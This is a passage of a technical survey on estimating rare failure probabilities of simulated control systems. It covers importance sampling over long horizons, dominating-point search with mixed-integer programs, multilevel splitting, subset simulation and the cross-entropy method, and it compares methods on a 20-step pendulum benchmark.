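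Over 200 steps, the pushes in a proposal run add up to about 100, give or take 14. Runs in which they add up to zero or less carry half of the total weight, but a sample of a million runs will almost certainly contain none of them. The average weight in such a sample would typically be about 0.01 instead of 1. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill prove the general result that, as the horizon grows, the weight of a run tends to zero with probability 1, although its expected value stays the same.

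Estimates of a failure probability can be too low for the same reason, and they are correct on average only because an occasional run has a very large weight.

The sample may show no sign of the problem. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) analyses what the estimator computes when the sample is too small for a badly chosen proposal. Either no run fails, or the estimate settles near the probability of a smaller event, which contains only the failures that the proposal can reach with that many runs. The sample may contain many failures with moderate weights but none of the most probable kind, whose weights are huge. The sample variance is then small, so error bars computed from it don't reveal the error. The same thing happens when the proposal misses a whole failure region. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events*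 (2026) reports a case with four equally likely regions and a proposal aimed at one, where the estimate was a quarter of the true value and the stated error was small.

### Only failing runs count

The table is alarming, but it describes the weights of all runs, and the estimator discards the ones that don't fail. The quantity that determines the error is

E[w² · (1 if the run fails, otherwise 0)] / μ²

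Subtracting 1 from this gives the squared relative error of a single run.

Suppose the system fails if the 200 pushes add up to at least 100. The true failure probability μ is 8 × 10⁻¹³, and under the shifted proposal half of all runs fail. The second moment over failing runs, divided by μ², is about 9, even though the second moment over all runs is 5 × 10²¹. The weights are largest in runs whose pushes add up to very little, and none of those runs fail. About 800 runs are enough for 10 percent accuracy, while plain Monte Carlo would need about 10¹⁴.

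Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, make the same point in general form. What matters is how well the proposal matches the distribution of failing runs, and its distance from the true distribution of all runs is beside the point. They build on a result by Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis, who showed that the required number of runs is roughly e^D. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average, over failing runs, of the logarithm of

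(probability of the run, given that it fails) / (probability of the run under the proposal)

For plain Monte Carlo this ratio is always 1/μ, so the rule correctly gives about 1/μ runs. For the 200-push example, the rule gives about 7 runs. Choi and Glynn independently reached the same rule for sums of many random steps, where D grows in proportion to the number of steps unless the proposal is well chosen.

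### The zero-variance proposal

A perfect proposal would draw only failing runs, each in proportion to its true probability:

q*(run) = p(run)/μ if the run fails, and 0 otherwise

The ideal proposal samples runs from the system's own distribution, conditioned on failure. Every run then fails and has a weight of exactly μ, the failure probability, so a single run gives the right answer at any horizon. But building this proposal requires μ, which the engineer is trying to find.

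The ideal can also be written one step at a time. Let V(s) be the probability that a run now in state s fails within the remaining steps, and suppose that each disturbance determines the next state. According to Corso and colleagues, the perfect proposal draws each disturbance with density

q*(d) = p(d) · V(next state)/V(current state)

If the current state has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in failure and a certain push would raise that to three in a million, the proposal makes that push three times as likely. The step's ratio is then 1/3. Multiplying the ratios for a whole failing run gives

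[V(s₀)/V(s₁)] · [V(s₁)/V(s₂)] · … · [V(s_{T−1})/1]

The intermediate values all cancel, leaving V(s₀), the failure probability from the starting state. A product of 10,000 ratios can therefore have zero variance, even though most of the individual ratios differ from 1.

A longer horizon therefore degrades importance sampling by compounding errors in the proposal. Suppose the ideal proposal draws the push at each step from a normal distribution, and the actual proposal gets the mean wrong by δ standard deviations every time. The second moment divided by μ² is then exp(δ²·T). This ratio stays below 10 over 20 steps if δ is less than about 0.34, but over 10,000 steps δ must be less than about 0.015.

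Meeting that standard requires knowing V accurately in every state a failing run passes through. For the pendulum, a grid over angle, angular velocity and time remaining would be enough. Grids are infeasible for an aircraft with 12 state variables, so much recent work trains neural networks to approximate the ideal proposal instead.

### When every disturbance has to go wrong

The sum of 200 pushes is an easy case. Take a system that fails only if every one of d independent disturbances exceeds a threshold, such as a monitor that raises a false alarm after d high readings in a row. The standard recipe is to find the most likely failing input and centre the proposal on it, which here means moving the mean of every disturbance to the threshold x. For disturbances that follow a standard bell curve, Bai, Dieker and Lam (2023), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Rare-Event Simulation*, calculate that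 the second moment divided by μ² is

( exp(x²) · Q(2x) / Q(x)² )ᵈ

where Q(x) is the probability that a single disturbance exceeds x.

With a threshold of one standard deviation, the expression in brackets is 2.46. For 20 disturbances, the result is about 6 × 10⁷, compared with about 10¹⁶ for Monte Carlo. Importance sampling is more than a hundred million times as efficient, but it still needs about six billion runs for 10 percent accuracy. This is partly because each disturbance in a proposal run has only an even chance of exceeding the threshold, so about one run in a million fails.

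This sampler meets the field's usual standard of quality, asymptotic optimality, which requires the relative error to grow more slowly than exponentially as the event becomes rarer. Bai and colleagues show that, for any fixed number of disturbances, the error grows polynomially, with an exponent that rises with that number. An asymptotically optimal sampler can therefore still be far too slow in practice. In the 20-disturbance example, raising the threshold from one standard deviation to three increases the ratio of the second moment to μ² from 6 × 10⁷ to 7 × 10¹².

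If failure depended only on the sum of the disturbances and had the same probability of 10⁻¹⁶, the second moment divided by μ² would be about 11 for any number of disturbances. This is because the shift matters in only one direction, and the proposal already matches the optimal distribution in all the others. The shape of the failure set can therefore matter more than the number of steps.

Even for the harder shape, a proposal that better matches the ideal one at each step greatly reduces the second moment. The ideal proposal draws every disturbance from the part of the bell curve above the threshold. An exponential curve that starts at the threshold and falls at a rate of 1.9 approximates this closely and reduces the factor per disturbance from 2.46 to 1.026. The second moment over μ² is then 1.7 for 20 disturbances and about 180 for 200, compared with 10⁷⁸ for 200 disturbances with the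 shifted bell curve. The growth is still exponential, but slow enough for 200 steps to be manageable.

That improvement was possible because the failure condition was known in advance. For a neural controller in a simulator, the engineer usually has to discover the shape by experiment.

### Finding the directions that matter

If a failure depends mainly on one weighted sum of the disturbances, the sampler has to find the weights. For the pendulum, the weights describe how strongly each push affects the final angle, and together they define a direction in the space of all pushes. Beh and colleagues derive how many more runs are needed when the sampler shifts the pushes in the wrong direction. In the 200-push example, even a shift of the best possible length needs roughly 660 times as many runs if it is 30 degrees off, and about 440,000 times as many if it is 45 degrees off. A direction picked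 at random in 200 dimensions would usually be within a few degrees of perpendicular to the right one.

*Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions* (Tong and Stadler, 2022) finds the direction by optimisation. Large deviation theory studies how the probabilities of very rare events shrink, and it shows that when a rare event happens, it usually happens in close to the most likely way. The method therefore searches for the most likely failing input, then takes the first and second derivatives of the simulator's output there. The first derivatives give the direction in which failure gets worse fastest, and the second derivatives identify the few directions in which the boundary of the failure set curves most.

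The sampler then uses the cross-entropy method to fit a Gaussian proposal in these few directions only. The method draws some runs, keeps the ones that fail, sets the proposal's mean and covariance to their weighted mean and covariance, and repeats. In every other direction the proposal keeps the true distribution, so those directions don't affect the weight. This leaves far fewer parameters to estimate, since a Gaussian in 200 dimensions has 200 means and 20,100 variances and covariances, while one in three dimensions has 3 and 6.

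Tong and Stadler assume that the random inputs are Gaussian, or can be computed from Gaussian ones, and that there is a single most likely failing input. They have no guarantee that the chosen directions are right. A poor choice makes the estimate noisier, but the weights are still correct.

The derivatives may be a bigger obstacle for neural controllers. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and the only curvature available to the method would come from the physics. The output of a collision-avoidance system jumps when it switches between separate advisories, and even the first derivatives don't exist at those jumps. If all 20 disturbances have to exceed a threshold, all 20 directions matter and there is no small subspace to find.

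Beh and colleagues prove that if the proposal's width can be adapted and failure depends on a single direction, the best bell-shaped proposal lowers D to about 0.42 for very rare failures, in any number of dimensions. But the resulting estimate has infinite variance, because the proposal is so narrow in the failure direction that runs far beyond the threshold are much rarer under it than in reality, which makes their weights huge.

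A sampler with infinite variance can give good estimates most of the time. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, force the variance of their proposals to be finite, but caution that finite variance alone does not make the estimate stable for a given number of runs. Beh and colleagues conjecture that Monte Carlo converges faster than their best bell-shaped proposal once there are enough runs for both to work. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, that means well over a billion runs, so the conjecture is of little use when that many runs are impractical.

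### Shorter products and capped weights

A run that first fails at step k needs only its first k ratios in the weight, because nothing that happens later can undo the failure. Per-decision importance sampling applies the same idea in off-policy evaluation, weighting the reward at each step by the ratios up to that step. With pushes shifted by 0.5, the product of the first ten ratios has a second moment of about 12, compared with 5 × 10²¹ for all 200. The benefit is smaller when failures happen late, since a failure at step 190 still needs 190 ratios.

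The sampler can also leave most steps alone, since a step that keeps the true distribution has a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose a 200-step flight consists of ten separate 20-step encounters with other aircraft, and every failure results from disturbances within one encounter. The proposal can pick one encounter at random for each run and shift the disturbances only there. The weight is then the run's true density divided by the average of its densities under the ten possible choices. Weights can be up to ten times as large as for a single encounter, but if the encounters are equally risky and failures are rare, the failure probability μ is also about ten times as large, so the relative error is no worse than for one 20-step encounter.

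Drawing some runs from the true distribution caps the importance weights. If half of the runs use the true distribution, half use the proposal, and each weight is divided by the average of the two densities, no weight can exceed 2 at any horizon. Corso and colleagues describe this technique, called defensive importance sampling, as a way to limit the worst-case variance. The mixture needs at most about twice as many runs as the better of its two parts would need alone. If the proposal is useless, that is still twice as many runs as Monte Carlo needs. Each run must use a single distribution throughout, because choosing again at every step would raise the cap from 2 to 2ᵀ.

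Another common adjustment divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. This introduces some bias but often reduces the variance. However, *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) shows by example that the error can still grow exponentially.

### Ratios of state frequencies

Liu, Tang and colleagues avoid the product altogether. Their aim is to predict a policy's average reward per step from data recorded under another policy. The average reward depends only on how often the policy visits each state and what it does there, and the order of the visits is irrelevant. Each recorded step can therefore have the weight

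(how often the new policy visits the state / how often the old one does) · (one-step ratio for the action)

In one example, an agent moves around a ring with an odd number of positions. The old policy steps clockwise with probability ρ and the new one with probability 1 − ρ, and every clockwise step earns a reward of 1. Both policies visit all positions equally often, so the ratio of visits is 1 and the weight is just the one-step ratio, the new policy's probability of the chosen step divided by the old policy's. With ρ = 0.6, this weight has a variance of 0.17 at any horizon. The product weight, which multiplies the one-step ratios from every step, has a variance of 21 after 20 steps and 2 × 10¹³ after 200.

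In most problems the new policy's visit frequencies are unknown, so the method has to learn the ratio between them and the frequencies in the recorded data. In the long run, a system enters each state as often as it is found there. The learned ratio is therefore correct if, after weighting by it, arrivals at every state match visits to that state. The method can check this on recorded steps without a model of the environment. In a simulated taxi problem with 2,000 states, the method became more accurate as the runs got longer, while methods that multiply the ratios from each step became less accurate.

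Weighting by state ratios assumes that the old policy visits every state, and that either the system settles into a single long-run pattern or later rewards count for less and less. Under similar conditions, with bounded ratios, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill prove that the variance of the estimated total reward over T steps grows no faster than T². Over short horizons, state ratios can do worse than the full product. In one of their two-step examples, the variance is 0.23 with full products, 0.27 with per-decision weights and 0.32 with exact state ratios, because errors at different steps offset each other less. Liu, Tang and colleagues also cite proofs that no estimator can avoid exponential growth in the worst case, so avoiding it requires exploiting some structure in the problem.

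The probability of failure over a fixed horizon is the probability that a run ever enters the unsafe set, and visit frequencies generally don't determine it. If 1 percent of all steps in a set of 100-step runs are unsafe, the failure probability could be 1 percent, with one run in a hundred unsafe throughout, or 100 percent, with a single unsafe step in every run. Chen and colleagues conclude that ratios of long-run visit frequencies are suited to estimating long-run averages, but that estimating the probability of reaching a state by a deadline can't entirely avoid the product of per-step likelihood ratios.

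Freezing each run when it fails does not avoid this problem. μ is then the share of runs in the frozen state at step T, but the ratio needed for that state is μ divided by the proposal's own failure rate, so finding the ratio is as hard as finding μ. Long-run frequencies do not help either, because if failure is always possible, every run eventually freezes under any policy.

State ratios fit better when the requirement is a rate, such as failures per flight hour. If the simulator restarts after each failure, the rate is an average reward in which each failure scores 1 and every other step scores 0. When failures are rare and the system soon forgets its starting state, the probability of at least one failure in T steps is approximately 1 − exp(−rate · T). The data must still cover the states that lead up to a failure, which ordinary operation seldom visits.

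## Using mixed-integer search to design importance sampling

Simulation may miss some of the failures that a proposal distribution has to cover. If engineers have the network's weights, a mixed-integer program can search for those failures exactly. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses a series of such programs to choose the proposal, then estimates the failure probability by importance sampling. The estimate is unbiased and its error has a proven bound, but the method can require solving a very large number of programs.

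### Finding the closest failures

The method assumes that the random inputs follow a normal distribution. Rescaling gives every input a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and removes any correlation between them. An input vector x is then less likely the further it lies from the origin, so the most likely failure is the closest one. The network computes a risk score g(x), and any input with a score of at least γ counts as a failure. The algorithm has five steps:

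1. Encode the network with big-M constraints, require g(x) ≥ γ, and minimise the squared distance |x|². The solution, a₁, is the most likely failing input.
2. Draw a flat boundary through a₁, at right angles to the line from the origin to a₁. Exclude everything beyond it by adding the constraint a₁·(x − a₁) < 0.
3. Solve the program again to find a₂, the closest failure that remains, and exclude everything beyond a₂ in the same way.
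4. Continue until the solver proves that no failures remain.
5. Sample from an equal mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each point, and apply the usual importance weights.

The points a₁, a₂ and so on are the dominating points of the failure set. The last program in step 4 is a full verification problem because the solver must prove that every failure lies beyond at least one of the boundaries.

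A two-neuron network shows the steps. Let g(x) = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), which equals |x|, and let γ = 4. The failure probability μ is the chance that a standard normal input lands at least four standard deviations from zero, about 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The first program returns 4 (or −4, equally close). Once inputs of 4 and above are excluded, the closest failure is −4. Also excluding those of −4 and below leaves no failures. The proposal distribution therefore draws half its samples around 4 and half around −4. It needs about 450 runs to reach a relative standard error of 10 percent, compared with about 1.6 million for plain Monte Carlo.

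### Why the boundaries limit the error

A proposal centred on a single point a gives an input x the weight exp(|a|²/2 − a·x). Beyond the boundary through a, the product a·x is at least |a|², so the weight is at most exp(−|a|²/2). In a mixture of r points, each point gets only 1/r of the samples, which raises this limit by a factor of r. Every failure lies beyond some boundary and a₁ is the closest point, so no failing run can have a weight above r·exp(−|a₁|²/2). This gives

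E[w² · (1 if the run fails, otherwise 0)] / μ² ≤ r · exp(−|a₁|²/2) / μ

As γ rises, μ shrinks about as fast as exp(−|a₁|²/2), apart from a polynomial factor. Bai and colleagues prove that the sampler's relative error therefore grows at most polynomially in γ for any piecewise-linear network, so it is asymptotically optimal. The relative error of plain Monte Carlo grows exponentially. In the two-neuron example, raising γ from 4 to 8 makes failure 50 billion times rarer but only doubles the number of runs needed.

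### What one missing point does

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) analyses a one-dimensional case in which the proposal covers only one of two dominating points. In the two-neuron example, such a proposal draws every sample around 4. About half of the runs then fail, which makes the proposal look good, but a sample falls below −4 only about once in 1.6 × 10¹⁵ runs. An experiment with 10,000 runs would almost certainly give a failure probability of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, half the true value, with a standard error of about 2 percent.

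A sample below −4 would have a weight of at least 26 billion. The remote chance of drawing one makes the true variance about 70 billion times that of plain Monte Carlo, but the variance computed from the 10,000 samples is small. If the missing region began at −3 instead, the experiment would report the same figure and the true probability would be 44 times as large. (The exact search would avoid that mistake, because it would find −3 first.)

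The same error appeared in a two-dimensional test with two dominating points and a failure probability as low as 4 × 10⁻²⁴. Arief and colleagues ran the cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution as its proposal. It found only one of the two points and underestimated μ by about half, while its reported relative error was mostly below 5 percent.

### Deep-PrAE: an upper bound for black-box simulators

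Many simulators are too complicated to encode as a mixed-integer program. For these, Arief and colleagues developed Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE). It runs the simulator on a first batch of inputs, labels each run as failing or safe, and trains a ReLU network to predict the label. The search for dominating points then uses this classifier in place of the simulator.

A classifier can overlook a failure region, which could cause the same hidden underestimate. Deep-PrAE therefore enlarges the learned failure set until it contains every true failure, and estimates the probability of the enlarged set, which is an upper bound on μ.

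The enlargement assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if an input causes a failure, any input at least as large in every coordinate also causes one. Suppose the inputs are how hard the car ahead brakes at two moments, and a run with the values 2 and 3 is safe. Under this assumption, every run with braking of at most 2 and then at most 3 is also safe, so one safe run shows that a whole rectangle of inputs is safe. Deep-PrAE adjusts the classifier's threshold until everything the classifier labels safe lies inside the rectangles from the safe runs. It checks this with another mixed-integer program.

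Arief and colleagues call the resulting guarantee a relaxed efficiency certificate. For any chosen ε and δ, the estimate falls below (1 − ε)·μ with probability at most δ, and the number of runs required grows only polynomially in log(1/μ). The certificate does not limit how far the estimate can exceed μ. With a poor classifier, the bound is still valid but may be too loose to be useful.

The rectangles alone also give a valid upper bound, but their jagged outline has many corners, each of which can add a dominating point. In the two-dimensional test, the rectangles had 64 dominating points, compared with two for the classifier, and gave an upper bound up to 100 times as loose.

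In a driving experiment in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an automated car follows a human-driven car for 60 seconds. The lead car's throttle changes at random every four seconds, which gives 15 random inputs. With the automated car's braking limited to 2 metres per second squared, the classifier had 42 dominating points, while the rectangles had 5,644 and took four times as long to search.

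Checking whether the crash probability is below 10⁻⁸ would take Deep-PrAE about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain Monte Carlo. However, the 1 percent relative error reported for those runs covers only the sampling noise around the upper bound, not the gap between the bound and the true probability. Plain simulation never produced a crash, so there was no direct estimate to compare with the bound. In a ten-step random walk, where a direct estimate was possible, the upper bounds were up to 2.5 times the true value.

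The evidence for monotonicity in the driving experiment is also limited. Arief and colleagues plotted the crash region for pairs of the first five inputs, with the other inputs fixed, and describe the task only as close to monotone. Early braking by the lead car could slow the follower and make later braking less dangerous, which would violate the monotonicity assumption and leave the upper bound without a guarantee.

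### Where the search stops scaling

The number of dominating points can make the exact search impractical even for a tiny network. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, added random noise to an image of a handwritten digit and estimated how often a classifier with 40 neurons would misread it. The search took a week to find the first 100 dominating points, and they stopped it there without knowing how many remained.

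| Test | Source | Random inputs | Network searched | Dominating points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem, one failure region | Bai and colleagues, 2020 | 2 | 100 + 100 neurons | 1 |
| Toy problem, two failure regions | Bai and colleagues, 2020 | 2 | 100 + 50 neurons | 2 |
| Telescope data | Bai and colleagues, 2020 | 10 | 20 + 20 neurons | 217 |
| Failure outside a ball | Arief and colleagues | 5 | 10, 15 or 20 hidden neurons | 49, 80 or 153 |
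| Car following | Arief and colleagues | 15 | Learned classifier | 42 |
| Handwritten digits | Bai and colleagues, 2021 | 784 | 20 + 20 neurons | 100 found, search unfinished |

None of these tests had a neural controller in a closed loop. The telescope and digit networks each make a single prediction, and the car in the driving experiment follows a standard formula, the Intelligent Driver Model.

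The number of dominating points depends on the shape of the failure set. A convex set needs only one. If failure means leaving a square centred on the origin, there are four points, one per side, and for a ten-dimensional cube there are 20. If failure means leaving a ball, there are infinitely many, because each flat boundary touches the ball at a single place. Deep-PrAE's classifier replaces the ball's curved surface with flat pieces. Adding neurons made the upper bound tighter but also increased the number of points.

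Each additional point requires solving another mixed-integer program and leaves fewer samples for the others. In the telescope test, 50,000 samples were divided among 217 points, or about 230 per point. If one region accounts for nearly all of the failure probability, most of those samples are wasted.

A longer horizon adds random inputs and often dominating points. A random walk that fails by crossing a limit at any of ten steps has ten dominating points, one for each step. For the pendulum, an exact search would need 20 linked copies of the controller in every mixed-integer program. Deep-PrAE avoids the copies by predicting the outcome directly from the pushes, but its classifier then has to learn a failure set in at least 20 dimensions.

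Learning that set can take a huge number of simulations. For d inputs and n first-stage runs, Arief and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the rectangles can overshoot the true failure set, which shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d). Halving the bound takes about four times as many runs with two inputs and about 33,000 times as many with 15. Checking the classifier against the rectangles also requires a 0/1 variable for every combination of safe run and input, or 15,000 variables for 1,000 safe runs and 15 inputs. The method can reduce this number by discarding any run whose rectangle lies inside another.

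The proof of polynomial error does not cover this growth, because it assumes that the network and the number of inputs stay fixed as failure becomes rarer. Even when there is only one dominating point, a sampler centred on it can be too slow to be practical. This happened with the alarm that needs 20 high readings in a row, whose failure set is convex.

### When a missing region does no harm

Bai and colleagues (2021) argue that a sampler often doesn't need every dominating point. Suppose the one-dimensional system fails above 4 or below −8, and the proposal draws every sample around 4. Failures below −8 account for only one part in 50 billion of μ, but leaving out their dominating point makes the variance about nine million times that of plain Monte Carlo. That extra variance comes from samples so unlikely that no real experiment would draw one, so the sampler's estimates would still be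 accurate in practice.

They therefore propose a different standard, probabilistic efficiency, which measures how close the estimate is likely to be to μ. A sampler meets the strong version if the likely relative discrepancy tends to zero as failure becomes rarer, while the number of runs grows more slowly than any power of 1/μ. The weak version only requires the discrepancy to stay below 100 percent of μ. With probability at least 1 − ε, the relative discrepancy after n runs is at most

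√( V / (n · (ε − n·h)) ) + m

V is the squared relative error of a single run for the failures that the proposal covers, h is the chance that a single run lands in the missing region, and m is that region's share of μ. The formula applies only while n·h is below ε, so the number of runs n must be small enough that probably none lands in the missing region. Under standard assumptions from large deviation theory, Bai and colleagues prove that covering only the most likely dominating point, or all of them if several tie, meets the strong version.

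On the digit classifier, proposals with 1 to 41 points gave nearly the same estimate. These estimates agreed with plain Monte Carlo where failures were common enough to check. Adding points tended to widen the confidence intervals. At the noise levels checked, about 20 percent of μ lay outside the boundary through the first point, but the one-point proposal still sampled these failures in almost 1 percent of its runs, with moderate weights.

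A missing region causes the extreme variance only if some of its failures lie inside the sphere that is centred on −a₁, the mirror image of the first point, and passes through a₁. In the one-dimensional example, this sphere covers −12 to 4, so a missing region causes the extreme variance if it starts at −8 but not if it starts at −12 or below.

Leaving points out does not work when the missing region is about as likely as the one covered. Bai and colleagues tested a random walk that could fail by crossing either an upper or a lower limit, with equal probability. The one-point sampler's estimates were 47 to 52 percent of those from the sampler with every point, with narrow confidence intervals. This meets the weak version of their standard but could mislead a regulator. In the rarest case, the full sampler gave 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ and the one-point sampler 0.9 × 10⁻⁷, so a regulator using the one-point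 estimate would have wrongly approved a system with a permitted limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

The shortcut is also less reliable when failures are only moderately rare. For a walk with a single limit, the one-point sampler's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value as little as 89 percent of the time. Coverage was about 95 percent when failures were much rarer. Bai and colleagues recommend the shortcut only when finding every point is infeasible.

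An engineer who stops the search early can sometimes prove that the missing failures are negligible. The search finds points in order of distance from the origin, so if the next point is at distance R, all remaining failures are at least that far away. With two inputs, the probability of a sample at least that far away is exp(−R²/2), or 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for R = 6. If the failures already covered have a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, the rest can add at most 0.05 percent. But with 784 inputs, a typical noise vector has a length of about 28 and almost all are longer than 6, so the distance gives no useful limit on the probability of the missing failures.

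## Splitting and learned sampling methods

An exact search for failure regions needs the network's weights and a controller small enough to encode. Without both, a sampler has to find dangerous runs by trial, usually by moving towards failure in stages. Multilevel splitting keeps the true distribution and copies the runs that come closest to failing. Most other methods use those runs to train a proposal distribution, often a neural network.

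### A product of common events

Thirty heads in a row from a fair coin have a probability of about 10⁻⁹, although each toss comes up heads half the time. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) uses coin tosses to introduce splitting, which Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described in 1951. The engineer chooses a danger score, such as the pendulum's largest lean so far, and a series of rising levels. Reaching the last level, K, means failure, so

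μ = P(reach level 1) · P(reach level 2, given level 1) · … · P(reach level K, given level K − 1)

*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies this to simulated driving:

1. Simulate N runs and record the fraction that reach the next level.
2. Discard the runs that don't reach it.
3. Replace each discarded run with a copy of a random survivor, up to the moment when the survivor first crossed the level.
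4. Simulate the rest of each copy with new random disturbances, then return to step 1 with these N runs.

The product of the recorded fractions is the estimate of μ.

If the failure probability μ is 10⁻⁹ and splitting uses nine levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1, then the squared relative error of one level's estimate from N runs is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1·N), or 9/N. If the levels are independent, the nine errors add up to about 81/N. A relative error of 10 percent then takes 8,100 runs per level, or about 73,000 in total, while plain Monte Carlo needs 10¹¹. A failure probability of 10⁻¹⁸ would take 18 levels and only four times as many total runs as splitting needs for 10⁻⁹.

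The spacing of the levels affects how many runs are needed. Three levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.001, would take about 900,000 runs, while 30 levels at 0.5 would take about 90,000. Engineers rarely know the right spacing in advance, so most programs set each level during sampling, at the score that a fixed share of the samples exceeds. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) gives the usual share as 10 to 30 percent. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) sets its levels this way for a driving policy.

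Splitting does not change the disturbance probabilities, so it needs no importance weights, whose product can collapse over a long horizon. It also directly estimates the quantity that matters for safety. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026), for example, uses it to estimate the probability that a system enters a set of faulty states before a deadline.

### Correlated copies and misleading scores

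The figure of 73,000 runs assumes independent samples, but ten copies of one run share the same beginning, so an unusual beginning affects all ten.

Copying a run doesn't work if chance enters only through the starting state, because the copy repeats the original exactly. Subset simulation, a form of splitting from structural engineering, instead treats all the random inputs of a run as one long vector. It changes the vector slightly, simulates the whole run again, and keeps the change only if the new run still reaches the current level and passes a random test that preserves the true distribution. This technique, called Markov chain Monte Carlo, produces samples that each resemble the one before.

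Correlation within the chain multiplies the squared error at each level by 1 + γ, where γ measures the correlation. At the first level γ is zero, because those samples are independent. If γ is 3 at the other eight levels, the example above needs about 270,000 runs instead of 73,000. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) adds that correlation between levels biases the final estimate by an amount proportional to 1/N. The random error is proportional to 1/√N, so the bias is usually negligible in comparison.

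When the horizon is long, the chain can almost stop moving. Suppose the program shifts all 200 pushes in a 200-step run together, each by a random amount of about half a standard deviation. The shifts nearly always make the pushes larger overall, and therefore less likely, so the test accepts only about one change in 2,000. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) notes that the original Metropolis algorithm, the simplest such chain, is unusable when there are many dimensions because its samples are too highly correlated. If the pushes follow a normal distribution, the program can first shrink each push slightly towards zero and then add the random amount, which preserves the distribution exactly. It then rejects a change only when the new run falls below the current level.

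A poor danger score is harder to fix. Subset simulation assumes that, as the level rises, the set of runs above it gradually approaches the true failure set. Suppose a driving simulation scores each run by the car's smallest distance to any other vehicle. Rear-end crashes usually follow several seconds of driving too close, so the levels lead towards them. A vehicle that speeds through a red light may miss the car by 20 metres, which scores as no more dangerous than ordinary traffic, even though a slightly different start would have caused a crash. The early levels fill up with runs in which vehicles follow too closely, and copying them produces more of the same. The estimate may then omit side-on crashes entirely and be too low with no sign of the error, as happens when a proposal misses a failure region.

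### The cross-entropy method

Like splitting, the cross-entropy method reaches very rare failures in stages, but it refits a proposal distribution, usually a normal distribution, to the most dangerous runs instead of copying them. In each round, it sets a threshold that the top tenth of the current batch exceed, or uses the true failure threshold if at least a tenth already fail. It then refits the proposal to the runs above the threshold, using their importance weights, and draws the next batch from the refitted proposal.

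The fit minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution of dangerous runs to the proposal. The weights correct the fit towards that true distribution. Without them, it would depend on the runs the current proposal happened to produce.

Suppose a system has one standard normal disturbance and fails if the disturbance exceeds 4, and the method adjusts only the proposal's mean. The top tenth of the first batch lies above 1.28 and averages 1.76, which becomes the new mean. The top tenth of the second batch lies above 3.04, and its weighted average is 3.32. More than a tenth of the third batch exceeds 4, so the threshold stops at 4 and the mean settles at 4.23. The method thus reaches an event with probability 3 × 10⁻⁵ in three batches.

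The method has trouble when failures lie on both sides of zero. If the system also fails below −4, the average of the dangerous disturbances is close to zero. A single normal distribution must either become very wide, which wastes runs near zero, or shift to one side and miss the failures on the other. A mixture of several normal distributions can cover both sides. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adapts such a mixture through a series of levels and reports accurate estimates for failure probabilities from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁵.

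### Proposals that read the state

In a closed loop, the same disturbance can be dangerous in one state and helpful in another. For example, a push to the right topples a pendulum that leans right but helps balance one that leans left. A state-dependent proposal therefore uses the current state to set the distribution of the next disturbance. It is usually a neural network, and its size does not have to grow with the horizon. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) trains proposals for language models.

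Bayes' rule gives the zero-variance proposal in a form that a neural network can learn. Let π(a|s) be the true probability of disturbance a in state s, V(s) the probability that a run now in s will fail, and Q(s,a) the same probability once a has occurred. Among runs that pass through s and later fail, the share with disturbance a is

q*(a|s) = π(a|s) · Q(s,a) / V(s)

For example, a pendulum leaning right might receive a push to the left, no push or a push to the right, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If the corresponding chances of a fall are 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, V(s) is their weighted average, 0.00343. Under the ideal proposal, the three options have probabilities of about 0.01, 0.12 and 0.87.

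Anyone who knew V exactly would already have the failure probability, so a learned proposal can only approximate this ideal.

### The 20-step pendulum

In 2022, Corso and colleagues tested two ways to learn such a proposal. Their policy-gradient method makes the disturbances from dangerous runs more likely, in proportion to each run's importance weight. Their value-based method trains a network to predict Q and then builds the proposal from the formula above. Both methods raise the failure threshold in stages, as the cross-entropy method does.

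The test system was the pendulum with a hand-written controller. The pendulum can fall to the left or right within 20 steps. Pushes were drawn either from a short list of fixed sizes, which gave a failure probability of 2.53 × 10⁻⁵, or from a normal distribution, which gave 1.96 × 10⁻⁵. Each method had 50,000 runs, in which plain Monte Carlo would produce about one failure. The table gives the average relative deviation from the reference probability over ten repetitions. A value of 0.5 means that estimates were off by half the reference probability on average.

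| Method | Fixed sizes, one proposal | Fixed sizes, four proposals | Normal pushes, one proposal | Normal pushes, two proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0.99 | – | 1.03 | – |
| Cross-entropy | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Value-based | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Policy gradient | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.10 |

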